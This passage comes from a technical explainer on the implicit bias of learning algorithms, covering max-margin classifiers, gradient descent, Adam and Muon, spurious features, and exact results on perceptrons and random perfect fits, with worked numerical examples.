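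The classifier can fit a wrong label with small weights on many irrelevant inputs. These weights add up to a large score on the mislabelled example but mostly cancel on new ones. The theorem requires d to be at least a constant times n² ln n. If the constant is 1, n = 100 requires about 46,000 dimensions, or α of about 0.002. But too many irrelevant inputs increase the error. In a simulation with 100 examples and 100 weakly useful inputs, the error fell as d rose above n, then increased again.

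The margin depends only on the lowest training score, but the other scores also help predict test error. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 networks to distinguish cars from birds, changing only the size of the random starting weights. They divided each network's scores by the product of its layers' norms, then plotted the scores in sorted order. Networks with a larger area under this curve had lower test error, and those with more scores close to the minimum had higher test error on average.

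### How much can a bias cost?

If a preference turns out to favour the wrong fits, the exponential bound limits the damage. Suppose that, for every training set, the learner gives no perfect fit more than B times its probability under uniform choice. Its chance of choosing a bad fit is then at most B times the share of bad fits. Averaging over training sets and applying the bound from Martinetz and colleagues gives

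probability of a bad fit ≤ B·R·e^(−εn)

To bring this below δ, the learner needs at most [ln R + ln B + ln(1/δ)]/ε examples, of which the bias adds no more than ln(B)/ε. At ε = 0.1, a bias factor of 1,000 adds at most 69 examples, and a factor of a million adds at most 138. Only a factor that grows like e^(εn) cancels the decline entirely, and this is the exponentially strong bias that Martinetz and Martinetz meant.

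A similar limit applies to how much a preference can help. If the learner picks each perfect fit with at least 1/B of the probability that uniform choice would give it, its chance of picking a bad one is at least 1/B of the chance under uniform choice.

For a soft penalty, B is the largest preference divided by the average one. For the arc with λ = 0.1, B is about 4.2, so the penalty requires at most 14 extra examples at ε = 0.1. For a required margin, B is one divided by the share of perfect fits that qualify. This share can be tiny in high dimensions. If the requirement halves the width of the set of perfect fits in each of 99 directions, B is 2⁹⁹ and the limit rises to 686 extra examples. This limit can grow in proportion to d, so it is small compared with n when n is much larger than d, but not when the two are similar.

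The max-margin classifier is a single point, so with continuous weights B is infinite and the argument gives no guarantee. A max-margin classifier can therefore be worse than a typical classifier that fits the training data perfectly.

### The centre of mass as an alternative

The max-margin classifier can lie far from most perfect fits. The Bayes point machine, which Ralf Herbrich, Thore Graepel and Colin Campbell described in 2001, instead uses the centre of mass of the perfect fits. This single classifier approximates the Bayes algorithm's vote over all of them. In the plane, the centre of mass is the midpoint of the arc, so for inputs of equal length it is also the max-margin classifier.

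With three weights, the classifiers with zero training error form a patch on a sphere, and each edge of the patch comes from one training example. If the inputs have equal lengths, the max-margin classifier is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the patch. If the patch is a long, thin triangle, that circle lies next to the short side, far from most of the area.

Suppose the correct classifier is equally likely to be anywhere in a small triangle of this shape. As the triangle becomes very thin, the mean angular error approaches 33 per cent of the triangle's length for the max-margin classifier, 27 per cent for a uniform draw and 20 per cent for the centre of mass. The max-margin classifier is therefore worse on average here than one picked at random. It is easier to compute than the centre of mass, because finding it is a standard convex optimisation problem, while estimating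 the centre of mass usually requires sampling many classifiers with zero training error.

### Spurious features

Large margins can also favour spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why classifiers rely on spurious features even when the true feature predicts every label.

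In the simplest case, each input has a shape coordinate equal to the label y and a background coordinate equal to +b or −b, and all four combinations of label and background occur. The max-margin classifier gives the background zero weight, because any weight on it would lower the score of the examples whose background contradicts the label.

The result changes if the classifier can memorise individual images. In an invented example, 100 training images have a shape coordinate of y. The background coordinate is 3y for 90 images and −3y for the other 10. Each image also has a private coordinate of size 10 that is zero for every other image. The weights are scaled so that every image scores at least 1 for its correct label. A classifier that uses only shape then needs a weight of 1, and its margin is 1. The max-margin classifier has a margin of 1.83. It puts a weight of 0.30 on shape and 0.17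 on background, and uses the private coordinates to supply the rest of each image's score.

A new image has a private coordinate that the classifier has never used. Its score towards the correct label is 0.80 if the background agrees with the label and −0.21 if it does not. The max-margin classifier therefore has a true error of 10 per cent, while the classifier that uses only shape makes no errors. Using the background to raise 90 scores and memorising the 10 exceptions both add little to the norm.

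In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in real images. They weighted rare groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, more heavily in the loss and measured the error on the group where each model did worst. The larger models reached zero training error.

| Data | Best small model, worst-group error | Larger models with zero training error |
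|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in portraits (CelebA) | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Giving rare groups extra weight has little effect as the penalty approaches zero. Multiplying an example's exponential loss by 9 is the same as lowering its score by ln 9, or about 2.2, which becomes negligible as the scores grow. Removing examples from the common groups works better. In the invented example, keeping only 10 images with each kind of background reduces the background weight to zero, and the max-margin classifier makes no errors on new images. Sagawa and colleagues found that an over-parameterised model trained on a balanced subset of less than 5 per cent of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

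In the same experiments, average error fell as the models grew, so a preference can improve true error while increasing error on rare groups. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regularised linear regression. Relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on new data from the same source, because the feature is still informative there. The harm appears when the correlation changes, so measuring true error on the original source cannot reveal it.

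## Which perfect fit does gradient descent choose without a penalty?

Gradient descent favours some perfect fits over others even when the training objective contains no penalty. Linear regression is the simplest case. With more weights than examples, many weight vectors w match all n training targets exactly. One step of gradient descent on the total squared error changes w by

−2h Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

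where h is the step size. Each step therefore adds a combination of the training inputs. If training starts at w = 0, the weights never leave the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such combinations.

The span contains exactly one perfect fit, and it is the shortest. Any other perfect fit gives the same n outputs, so it equals this one plus a vector v at right angles to every training input. By Pythagoras, its squared length is larger by ‖v‖². Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the minimum-norm fit, although the objective has no norm term.

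When training starts from any other point, the part of the weights at right angles to the inputs never changes. Gradient descent therefore reaches the perfect fit closest to where it started (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Suppose the only training input is (1, 0.8) and its target is 1. Training from zero gives the weights (0.61, 0.49), while training from (1, −1) gives (1.49, −0.61), a weight vector about twice as long.

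In linear regression, gradient descent from a random start can sample a typical perfect fit exactly. This happens when the starting weights are drawn from the base measure, here a Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate. Conditioning that Gaussian on the n training outputs fixes the part of w inside the span of the training inputs and leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged. Gradient descent moves the part inside the span to the same fixed value and leaves the rest where it started, so the trained weights have the conditioned distribution.

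Starting from zero is better on average than starting from random weights. For a new input at distance q from the span of the training inputs, the random part of the weights adds σ²q² to the expected squared error, whatever the correct target is. The minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent reaches from zero, is the average of these random fits and avoids the extra error.

### Separable data and the max-margin limit

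Classification with the logistic loss has no minimum-norm solution of this kind, because longer weights always reduce the loss once every training score is positive. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of w nevertheless converges to the max-margin classifier. Their argument is easiest to follow with the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss for large scores. Write s_i = y_i(w·x_i) for the training scores. Each step then moves the weights in the direction

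Σ exp(−s_i) y_i x_i

This sum is never zero at finite weights, because any vector that separates the classes has a positive inner product with every y_i x_i, and therefore with the sum. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if all the training scores grow without limit.

As the scores grow, the examples with the smallest scores increasingly dominate the sum. Suppose the direction of w has nearly settled and one example scores 1.5 times as high as another. When their scores are 20 and 30, the higher-scoring example contributes e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, times as much per unit of input length. Eventually almost all of the change in w comes from the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors.

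The starting weights become negligible as w grows, so its direction approaches a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. A classifier of this form, in which the support vectors all have the same score and every other example scores higher, satisfies the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem. That problem is convex and has one solution, so the limit must be the max-margin classifier. After t steps the weights are

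w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with all training scores at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm appears because a support vector with score s gains only about e^(−s) per step, so reaching a score of s takes about e^s steps.

Gradient descent without a penalty reaches the same limit that Rosset and colleagues found for a vanishing norm penalty. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the score, and show that it fails for losses with heavier tails. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that the result also holds for large constant step sizes, at which the loss can rise and fall before it settles.

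### How long the limit takes

The training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w and the max-margin direction usually falls only as 1/log t. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, so a thousand steps become a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, expresses the rate as the number of steps needed to bring the cosine of the angle between the two directions to within δ of 1, which is about exp(1/√δ), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reaching an angle of 8° then takes about 25,000 steps, and reaching 0.8° takes about 10⁴⁴. Nacson and colleagues prove that increasingly large steps can improve the rate to log t/√t for the exponential loss.

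The classifier that training returns can therefore be far from the limit. The table shows this for the same 36° arc of perfect fits, with the two training inputs at its ends differing in length by a factor of ten. Training uses gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.01. The mean error assumes, as before, that the correct angle is equally likely to be anywhere in the arc.

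| Steps | Distance from the midpoint of the arc | Mean angular error |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 (first perfect fit) | 18° | 18° |
| About 150 | 0° | 9° |
| 1,000 | 10.4° | 12.0° |
| 1,000,000 | 14.0° | 14.5° |
| Limit (max-margin) | 14.9° | 15.2° |

The longer input supplies most of the gradient in the first few steps, so the boundary enters the arc at the end set by the shorter input. After that, training error stays at zero, but the shorter input has the lower score and supplies most of the gradient, which pushes the boundary past the midpoint towards the other end. Stopping after 150 steps gives the best classifier in the arc. After 1,000 steps the mean error equals that of a uniform draw, and with more steps it is higher.

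Longer training slightly reduced the validation error in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, who trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation. Between epochs 400 and 2,000, the training error fell from 0.07 per cent to zero and the validation error from 9.1 to 8.92 per cent. Another 2,000 epochs reduced the validation error only to 8.9 per cent. From epoch 400 to 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because growing weights increase the loss on every image that the network still misclassifies. Stopping training when the validation loss rises would therefore end it too early to reach the lowest validation error.

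Some guarantees also apply before the limit. Bao proves that the classifier roughly aligns with the max-margin direction early in training, but the guaranteed cosine is typically only about √γ, where γ is the margin and the inputs have length at most 1. For a margin of 0.25, this means an angle of about 60°. Vardi describes a more useful result by Ohad Shamir, which shows that long before the direction converges, the classifier has a large enough margin on enough of the training examples to generalise well.

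### Stationary points in deeper networks

In a fully connected linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices together, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps still finds the Euclidean max-margin classifier if the loss goes to zero. Combining the weights differently can replace the Euclidean norm with another. In a two-layer diagonal network, each input coordinate has its own pair of weights u and v, and the classifier's weight w on that coordinate is their product. For a given w, u² + v² is smallest when u and v both have size √|w|, which makes the sum 2|w|. Keeping u and v small across all coordinates therefore keeps the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the |w|, small. This favours classifiers that use few coordinates.

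The best general result for nonlinear networks is weaker. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved it in 2020 for homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms or shortcuts, the kind that Wei and colleagues studied with a norm penalty. The problem is to minimise the length of the vector containing all the network's weights while keeping every training score at least 1. Once the loss is small enough, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of this problem, where the first-order conditions for an optimum hold. Vardi stresses that such a point need not be even a local optimum.

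The two-layer diagonal network with the single training input (1, 0.8) and label +1 has a bad stationary point of this kind. The best solution uses only the first coordinate and has a squared length of 2. If both weights of the first pair start at exactly zero, they stay there, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Training then finds a solution that uses only the second coordinate and has a squared length of 2.5. This point is not a local optimum, because giving the first pair even tiny positive values would allow a shorter solution. A random start would almost never set both weights to zero, but the theorem does not exclude other poor stationary points.

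Wei and colleagues' guarantee for penalised networks applies to the global minimum, so the two theorems together do not show that training finds the largest margin a network allows. However, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Position* that Lyu and Li trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR and found that a smoothed version of the margin kept increasing after training error reached zero. Turning this growth into a guarantee of accuracy requires a bound on true error in terms of the margin, and Vardi notes that nobody knows whether existing bounds are tight enough for realistic amounts of data.

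### Adam and the largest-coordinate norm

Gradient descent leads to a Euclidean margin because, among all weight changes of a given Euclidean length, a step along the negative gradient reduces the loss fastest. Steepest descent generalises this to other norms. If the norm is the size of the largest coordinate, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On separable data, full-batch steepest descent with suitably decreasing steps maximises the margin under the norm that defines its steps.

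If the weights must give the training input (1, 0.8) a score of 1, the shortest weights are (0.61, 0.49) under the Euclidean norm and (0.56, 0.56) under the largest-coordinate norm. The first classifier labels the new input (1, −1.1) as +1, while the second labels it as −1.

Adam, the standard optimiser for large neural networks, lies between these two cases. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's recent typical size plus a small stability constant c. While gradients are much larger than c, the division cancels out their size, so each weight moves by roughly the same amount. Once they are much smaller than c, the divisor is nearly constant, so Adam behaves like gradient descent.

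On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so any positive c eventually becomes large relative to them. Earlier proofs showed that Adam maximises the largest-coordinate margin when c = 0 and the Euclidean margin when c > 0. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long the switch takes when c is small. If the step size decreases as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/c). Lowering c from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the default in the PyTorch software library, makes the switch take about four times as long.

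The classifier changes much later than the updates do. When the updates change character, the weights have already grown to a length of order log(1/c), and turning a vector that long requires a movement of similar length. But the distance the weights move now grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes, as in ordinary gradient descent, so the number of steps required grows as a power of 1/c. If step sizes decrease as 1/t, the number of steps grows exponentially in a power of 1/c.

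Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. At the smallest c they tried, 10⁻¹¹, Adam's updates had become almost identical to gradient descent's, but 83 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of classifier remained. For linear classifiers trained on full batches with a small c, the largest-coordinate margin therefore better describes what Adam returns after any realistic amount of training, even though the Euclidean margin describes its limit.

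### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, an optimiser used for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix has singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The idealised version of Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same directions but singular values all equal to 1. This is steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value, and it maximises the spectral margin.

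Computing this replacement exactly is slow, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient matrix G by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) plus 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, with a small enough step size, a linear classifier trained this way converges to the same max-margin solution as gradient descent. This holds for any fixed number of polynomial applications and any positive constant in place of 10⁻⁷.

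The reason resembles the one for Adam. When G is tiny, the constant dominates the divisor and the polynomial receives a matrix close to zero. Near zero the polynomial multiplies its input by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485, and the update is approximately

485 G / 10⁻⁷

This is a gradient descent step with a very large step size. The approximation requires a gradient norm well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training loss of Soudry and colleagues' network was still 3 × 10⁻⁵ after 4,000 epochs, so ordinary training may well end before the approximation holds.

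Removing the constant does not restore the spectral bias. Wu and colleagues consider a single training matrix, which is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius max-margin solution weights the two entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral max-margin solution weights them equally. Five iterations of Muon's usual polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller entry gets the larger weight and the result matches neither max-margin solution.

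They do recover the spectral margin with a simpler cubic polynomial if the number of rounds per step grows logarithmically with the number of steps. By step 300,000, their schedule requires 63 rounds per step instead of five. For the usual polynomial, their proof also requires a constant that varies randomly with the size of the gradient.

### Mini-batches

Most training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent still converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction if its steps are small enough. Methods that discard the size of the gradient are less robust to small batches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) constructs a dataset on which sign-based descent never reaches zero training error.

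The dataset has one example from each class, (1, −ε) and (ε, −1), with ε between 0 and 1. Their coordinates have the same signs but their labels differ. If training uses one example at a time and keeps only the signs of the gradient, the two examples produce opposite updates. A step that raises one example's score lowers the other's, so the weights move back and forth along a line, and no point on this line classifies both examples correctly. A full-batch gradient keeps the relative sizes of the coordinates until it has added the two examples together, and it separates them easily.

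Momentum, which averages recent gradients, reduces the problem. If an epoch contains m batches, every input has ℓ1 norm at most R and β is the share of the running average that carries over at each step, Li and colleagues guarantee a margin approaching at least

γ − 2(1 − β) m(m² − 1) R

where γ is the largest possible margin. The guarantee is demanding. With ten batches, R = 1 and γ = 0.1, it is positive only if β is above 0.99995. In their simulation with ten batches, normalised gradient descent approached the max-margin solution with β = 0.99, so the true requirement can be much milder.

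They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient with a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch, restores the full-batch bias for any batch size, although convergence may be slower. With single-example batches and neither remedy, the bias can be of a different kind. On a dataset where every input lies along its class's own axis, sign-based and normalised descent converge to a direction that, unlike a margin, depends on how many examples each class has and not on the lengths of the inputs.

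### Starting weights and the limits of norms

On separable data, the starting weights do not affect the max-margin limit of a linear classifier, but they matter in regression and in any network whose training stops before the limit. Vardi describes a version of the diagonal network in which the weight on coordinate j is u_j² − v_j². If every u_j and v_j starts at the same value a, the classifier's weights start at zero for any a, but a still determines which norm training minimises.

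For a single training example, we can solve gradient descent with infinitesimal steps exactly. The rate of change of each u and v is proportional to its current value, so they grow or shrink exponentially, and the weight on coordinate j becomes

a² [exp(k x_j) − exp(−k x_j)]

where k increases until the output matches the target. With the input (1, 0.8), a target of 1 and a = 10, k stays so small that the exponentials are almost straight lines. The result is (0.61, 0.49), the minimum Euclidean norm. With a = 0.1 it is (0.75, 0.32). With a = 0.001, k must become large, the first coordinate outgrows the second, and the result is (0.95, 0.06), close to the minimum ℓ1 norm at (1, 0).

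In some models, no norm describes the bias. In matrix factorisation, gradient descent trains a product of matrices to match a few known entries of an unknown matrix. Researchers had conjectured that training from small weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed in 2020 that training can instead drive every norm towards infinity.

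A 2×2 matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose the two off-diagonal entries must equal 1, the lower right entry must equal 0, and the upper left entry p is unknown. Setting p = 0 gives the smallest norm. If training starts from factors whose product has a positive determinant and takes infinitesimal steps, the determinant stays positive, because its rate of change is proportional to its own value. Once the off-diagonal entries equal 1, the determinant is p times the lower right entry, minus 1, so p must exceed 1 divided by the lower right entry. When that entry has fallen to 0.001, p must be more than 1,000, and it grows without limit as the fit improves.

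In the process, one singular value becomes much larger than the other, so the matrix approaches rank one. Razin and Cohen proposed that a preference for low rank explains the bias better than any norm does. Later work found that training from infinitesimal weights acts like a procedure that increases the rank one step at a time. This preference for low rank helps when the unknown matrix has low rank.

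Without a penalty, gradient descent does not always choose the perfect fit with the smallest norm or rank. Vardi reports that gradient descent on the squared loss does not minimise rank in some two-layer ReLU networks. For a single ReLU unit, no non-constant function of the weights describes which perfect fit gradient descent chooses when it starts from zero weights. The norm is still a rough guide for a single unit, because the solution's norm is at most twice that of the smallest-norm perfect fit.

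### Preferred fits and accurate fits

These theorems establish which perfect fits training moves towards. They don't cover true error, and those fits need not be more accurate than the others. In the arc example, gradient descent moves steadily towards the largest margin while its mean error rises from 9° to 15.2°. Fan and Szepesvári also note that Adam's late change of direction can raise or lower true error, depending on the data.

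In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) compare ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, the full-batch version of idealised Muon without momentum. They found a case where rearranging the data reverses which of the two is better. Each input is a matrix containing a signal that all members of its class share and a "shortcut" unique to that example, which lets the classifier memorise its label. Some training labels are wrong, but they measure true error against the correct labels.

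In one simulation with 100 examples, 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. When all the shortcuts shared a direction, spectral descent was almost perfect on new data, while gradient descent was close to chance. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent was substantially better. Both methods fitted all the noisy labels in both settings.

The difference comes from giving all directions equal strength. If the shortcuts share a direction, the classifier can memorise every label along that one direction, and the signal can have comparable strength. If the shortcuts are spread out, memorising n labels takes n directions, all at full strength, and the signal ends up much weaker than any of them. With exactly perpendicular shortcuts, the signal disappears from the limit and the classifier is no better than chance. The spectral margin alone is not enough to predict this, because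 many classifiers can share the largest spectral margin and differ in true error.

Training time also matters. Braun and colleagues prove that a single step of spectral descent can fit all the noisy labels and have a much lower true error than the limit. At the first step all examples count equally, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the mislabelled examples and the classifier picks up the signal at full strength. With spread-out shortcuts, later steps shift weight to the mislabelled examples until the two groups balance and their contributions to the signal nearly cancel.

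## In exactly solvable models, does training beat the typical perfect fit?

To tell whether training chooses better than chance, we need to know how accurate the other perfect fits are. Theorists can calculate this exactly for a few simple models. The oldest is the noiseless teacher perceptron, in which a linear classifier with random weights, the teacher, labels random vectors with d independent Gaussian coordinates. A linear student learns from n of these labelled vectors. The calculations let n and d grow together with α = n/d fixed. Differences between training sets then average out, so the true error depends only on α and how the perfect fit is chosen.

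That error depends only on the overlap R, which is the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's:

E = arccos(R)/π

### A constant factor when data are plentiful

*Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) lists the large-α errors of a random perfect fit, the max-margin classifier and the Bayes vote over all perfect fits. All three errors fall in proportion to 1/α, so the constants determine how many examples each method needs to reach a given error.

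| Classifier | True error for large α | Examples needed, relative to a random fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random perfect fit | 0.625/α | 100% |
| Max-margin classifier | 0.5005/α | 80% |
| Bayes vote | 0.442/α | 71% |

In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) obtain the same values for the max-margin classifier and the Bayes vote. They prove the formula for the max-margin value, and earlier work had proved the one for the Bayes vote. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the max-margin classifier, so in this model it eventually beats the typical perfect fit, but only by a fifth.

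The Bayes vote beats a random fit by a factor of √2. Given the training data, the teacher is equally likely to be any of the perfect fits, so two random perfect fits have the same overlap R with each other as each has with the teacher. The average of many such fits has squared length R and inner product R with the teacher, so the cosine of its angle to the teacher is R/√R = √R. When R is close to 1, taking the square root halves the gap 1 − R, which reduces the angle by a factor of √2. Manfred Opper and David Haussler derived the same limiting factor for noisy training examples in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991).

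The average of the perfect fits is their centre of mass and is also a perfect fit. Buhot and colleagues give a new derivation of an existing loss function for which gradient descent finds a classifier as accurate as this average, and their simulations agreed with the theory. This classifier lies close to the boundary of the set of perfect fits, with some training examples almost on its decision boundary. The max-margin classifier keeps every example at least about 1.004/α from its decision boundary. As in the thin triangle of perfect fits, the point farthest from all the edges is not the centre of mass.

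A norm penalty can remove nearly all of the difference. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression with the best penalty strength λ has a true error about 0.00001 above the Bayes vote's. The best λ falls towards zero as α grows, and keeping λ fixed makes the error fall more slowly.

Standard generalisation bounds are too loose to predict these results. A uniform bound over all weight vectors falls only as 1/√α, while the max-margin classifier's actual error falls as 1/α. Aubin and colleagues calculate that a margin-based bound grows as √α, because the largest possible margin shrinks as 1/α.

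### A larger gap when data are scarce

Buhot and colleagues also give an equation for the overlap at any α. Solving it numerically gives these errors:

| α | Random perfect fit | Bayes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 42% |
| 1 | 34% | 25% |
| 10 | 6% | 4% |

For small α, the random fit's overlap with the teacher is about 0.64α, and the vote's overlap is the square root of that. With one example per hundred dimensions, the overlaps are 0.006 and 0.08. Both classifiers are poor, but the vote's advantage over guessing is more than ten times the random fit's.

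Some training methods do worse than a random perfect fit. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero weights, reaches the minimum-norm fit to the labels +1 and −1. At α = 1, Aubin and colleagues find that this fit has a true error of 50 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a random perfect fit. With as many examples as weights, only one weight vector gives exactly the required scores, and it needs very large weights in directions where the training inputs barely vary. A strong enough penalty removes this problem at α = 1. But even with the best penalty, the method's error falls only as 0.24/√α for large α. At α = 100, this is 2.4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random perfect fit.

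If the weights can only be +1 or −1, training may be unable to beat the typical perfect fit. Beyond α = 1.448, the teacher is the only perfect fit in the large-d limit, so a preference among perfect fits can't change the result. Haussler and colleagues derived an entropy formula which shows that, at α = 1, every perfect fit other than the teacher almost certainly has a true error between about 8.5 and 50 per cent, so a learner can beat all of these fits only by finding the teacher itself.

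### Random perfect fits to real images

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, measured the errors of random perfect fits on real data. They found these fits with LIN-ESS rather than by guess and check. LIN-ESS samples from a Gaussian distribution restricted by linear constraints. For a linear classifier, each training example imposes one such constraint, because its score must have the correct sign. The algorithm moves from one perfect fit to another without rejecting any draws, so successive samples are correlated. Theisen et al. dropped the first 1,000 samples and kept every tenth one after that.

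The tasks were to separate handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST and shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each image has 784 pixels. For each training set, 10,000 classifiers were drawn and tested on 5,000 images. With 350 training images, nearly all the perfect fits for the digits had a test error below 5 per cent. About 60 per cent of the perfect fits for the clothing had an error below 5 per cent, and nearly all had one below 8 per cent.

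Much worse perfect fits also exist. Theisen and colleagues found some by adding misleading training points, built from sign-reversed copies of the real inputs, and running gradient descent on the enlarged set. These classifiers fitted all the original images but mislabelled almost every test image. They must be extremely rare, since random sampling showed that nearly all perfect fits are accurate.

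Theisen and colleagues also found that the errors became more alike as the models grew. They passed the images through N random ReLU units with fixed weights and sampled only the weights of the final linear classifier. As N increased with n/N fixed, the errors concentrated around one value, which was higher for clothing than for digits. They saw the same concentration in simulations with two Gaussian clouds in 50 to 1,000 dimensions. They conjectured that it occurs much more generally, and concluded that good classifiers are abundant among perfect fits.

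They use "good" to mean far better than the worst perfect fit. A typical error of a few per cent meets that standard, but a trained classifier could still have a much lower error.

### Weak signals in many dimensions

Chen and El Alaoui proved the conjecture for two models of linear classification with small α, but found that the typical perfect fit can be poor. They draw a unit weight vector uniformly from those that classify all the training examples with a margin of at least κ. In the Gaussian mixture model, the two classes are clouds centred at distance √s on either side of the origin, with unit variance in every direction. In the logistic model, there is one cloud, and the probability of the label +1 rises smoothly along a true direction:

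P(y = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−z√s))

where z is the input's coordinate in that direction. Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio, and both models have label uncertainty that no classifier can remove.

A classifier's performance again depends on its overlap x with the true direction. In the Gaussian mixture, the true error is Φ(−x√s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For s = 1, the error falls from 50 per cent at x = 0 to 15.9 per cent at x = 1.

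The theorem says that the share of perfect fits with an overlap near x is approximately

exp(−d·I(x))

The function I(x) is zero at a single value x* and positive elsewhere, so as d grows, all but an exponentially small share of the perfect fits have overlaps close to x*. This holds for almost every training set if α is below a threshold that depends on s and, when κ is positive, also on κ. Chen and El Alaoui do not give a numerical value for the threshold.

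For the Gaussian mixture with κ = 0, x* satisfies

x/√(1 − x²) = α √(s(1 − q)) M

Here q is the overlap between two random perfect fits after we remove the true direction from both. M is an average of φ(t)/Φ(−t), where φ is the normal density and t is a random quantity that depends on x and q. When α is small, x, q and t are all close to zero, so M is close to φ(0)/Φ(0) = 0.80. The typical overlap is then about

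x* ≈ 0.80 α√s

A simple alternative is to multiply each training input by its label and average the results. The average has a component of length √s in the true direction and random noise of length about √(d/n) = 1/√α in the others. Its overlap is therefore

√(αs/(1 + αs))

which is close to √(αs) when αs is small. For α = 0.01 and s = 1, the average has an overlap of 0.1, compared with 0.008 for the typical perfect fit. Their true errors are 46.0 and 49.7 per cent. With 30 examples in 3,000 dimensions, the average is almost certain to be a perfect fit itself. Each example contributes strongly to its own score, and the other 29 add too little noise to change the sign.

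A random fit does so much worse because it is mostly noise. For small α, q is about 0.64α, so random perfect fits share a component of length √q, or 0.08 in this example. That component has an overlap of 0.1 with the true direction, as does the average of the training examples. The rest of each fit is independent noise, so the typical overlap is 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008. Averaging many random perfect fits would remove the noise and recover an overlap of 0.1. Random starting weights raise the error in linear regression for a similar reason.

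### Gradient descent against the typical fit

Chen and El Alaoui compared the typical perfect fit with two practical algorithms in 3,000 dimensions, with κ = 0 and s = 1. The first was gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the second was a convex program that looks for the perfect fit closest in direction to the average of the label-times-input vectors. They ran 20 trials at each α value tested, from 0.01 to 1. Both algorithms beat the typical fit at every one of these values in both data models.

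For small α, this advantage needs little optimisation. If the average is already a perfect fit, the convex program returns it unchanged. Gradient descent from zero weights also takes its first step in the direction of the average, because all examples have the same influence on the gradient when their scores are zero. With the step size of 1.5 that Chen and El Alaoui used, this step raises the training scores at α = 0.01 to around 2,000. The gradient is then far below their stopping threshold, so training would end after one step and beat a random draw without the slow approach to the maximum margin.

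If every true direction is equally likely beforehand, no method can choose a more accurate direction for the Gaussian mixture than the average, because the posterior distribution of the true direction is symmetric around it. The two algorithms should therefore match the best possible classifier at α = 0.01. The published comparison shows a lower Bayes error partly because it measures squared distance to the true unit vector. The Bayes estimate can reduce this distance by being shorter than one unit, while the other estimates have unit length. The squared distance is about 0.99 for the Bayes estimate and 1.80 for a unit-length estimate, although both have the same direction and make the same predictions.

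A random draw from the posterior has an overlap of αs/(1 + αs), or 0.0099, which is barely better than the 0.008 of a random perfect fit. The draw also usually does not fit the training data perfectly. The Bayes estimate is good because it averages over the posterior.

A perfect fit that does as well as the average is very rare. When α is small, the overlaps of random perfect fits have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.018. An overlap of 0.1 is about five standard deviations above the typical value, so fewer than one perfect fit in a million reaches it. In 30,000 dimensions with the same α and s, an overlap of 0.1 would be about 16 standard deviations above the typical value.

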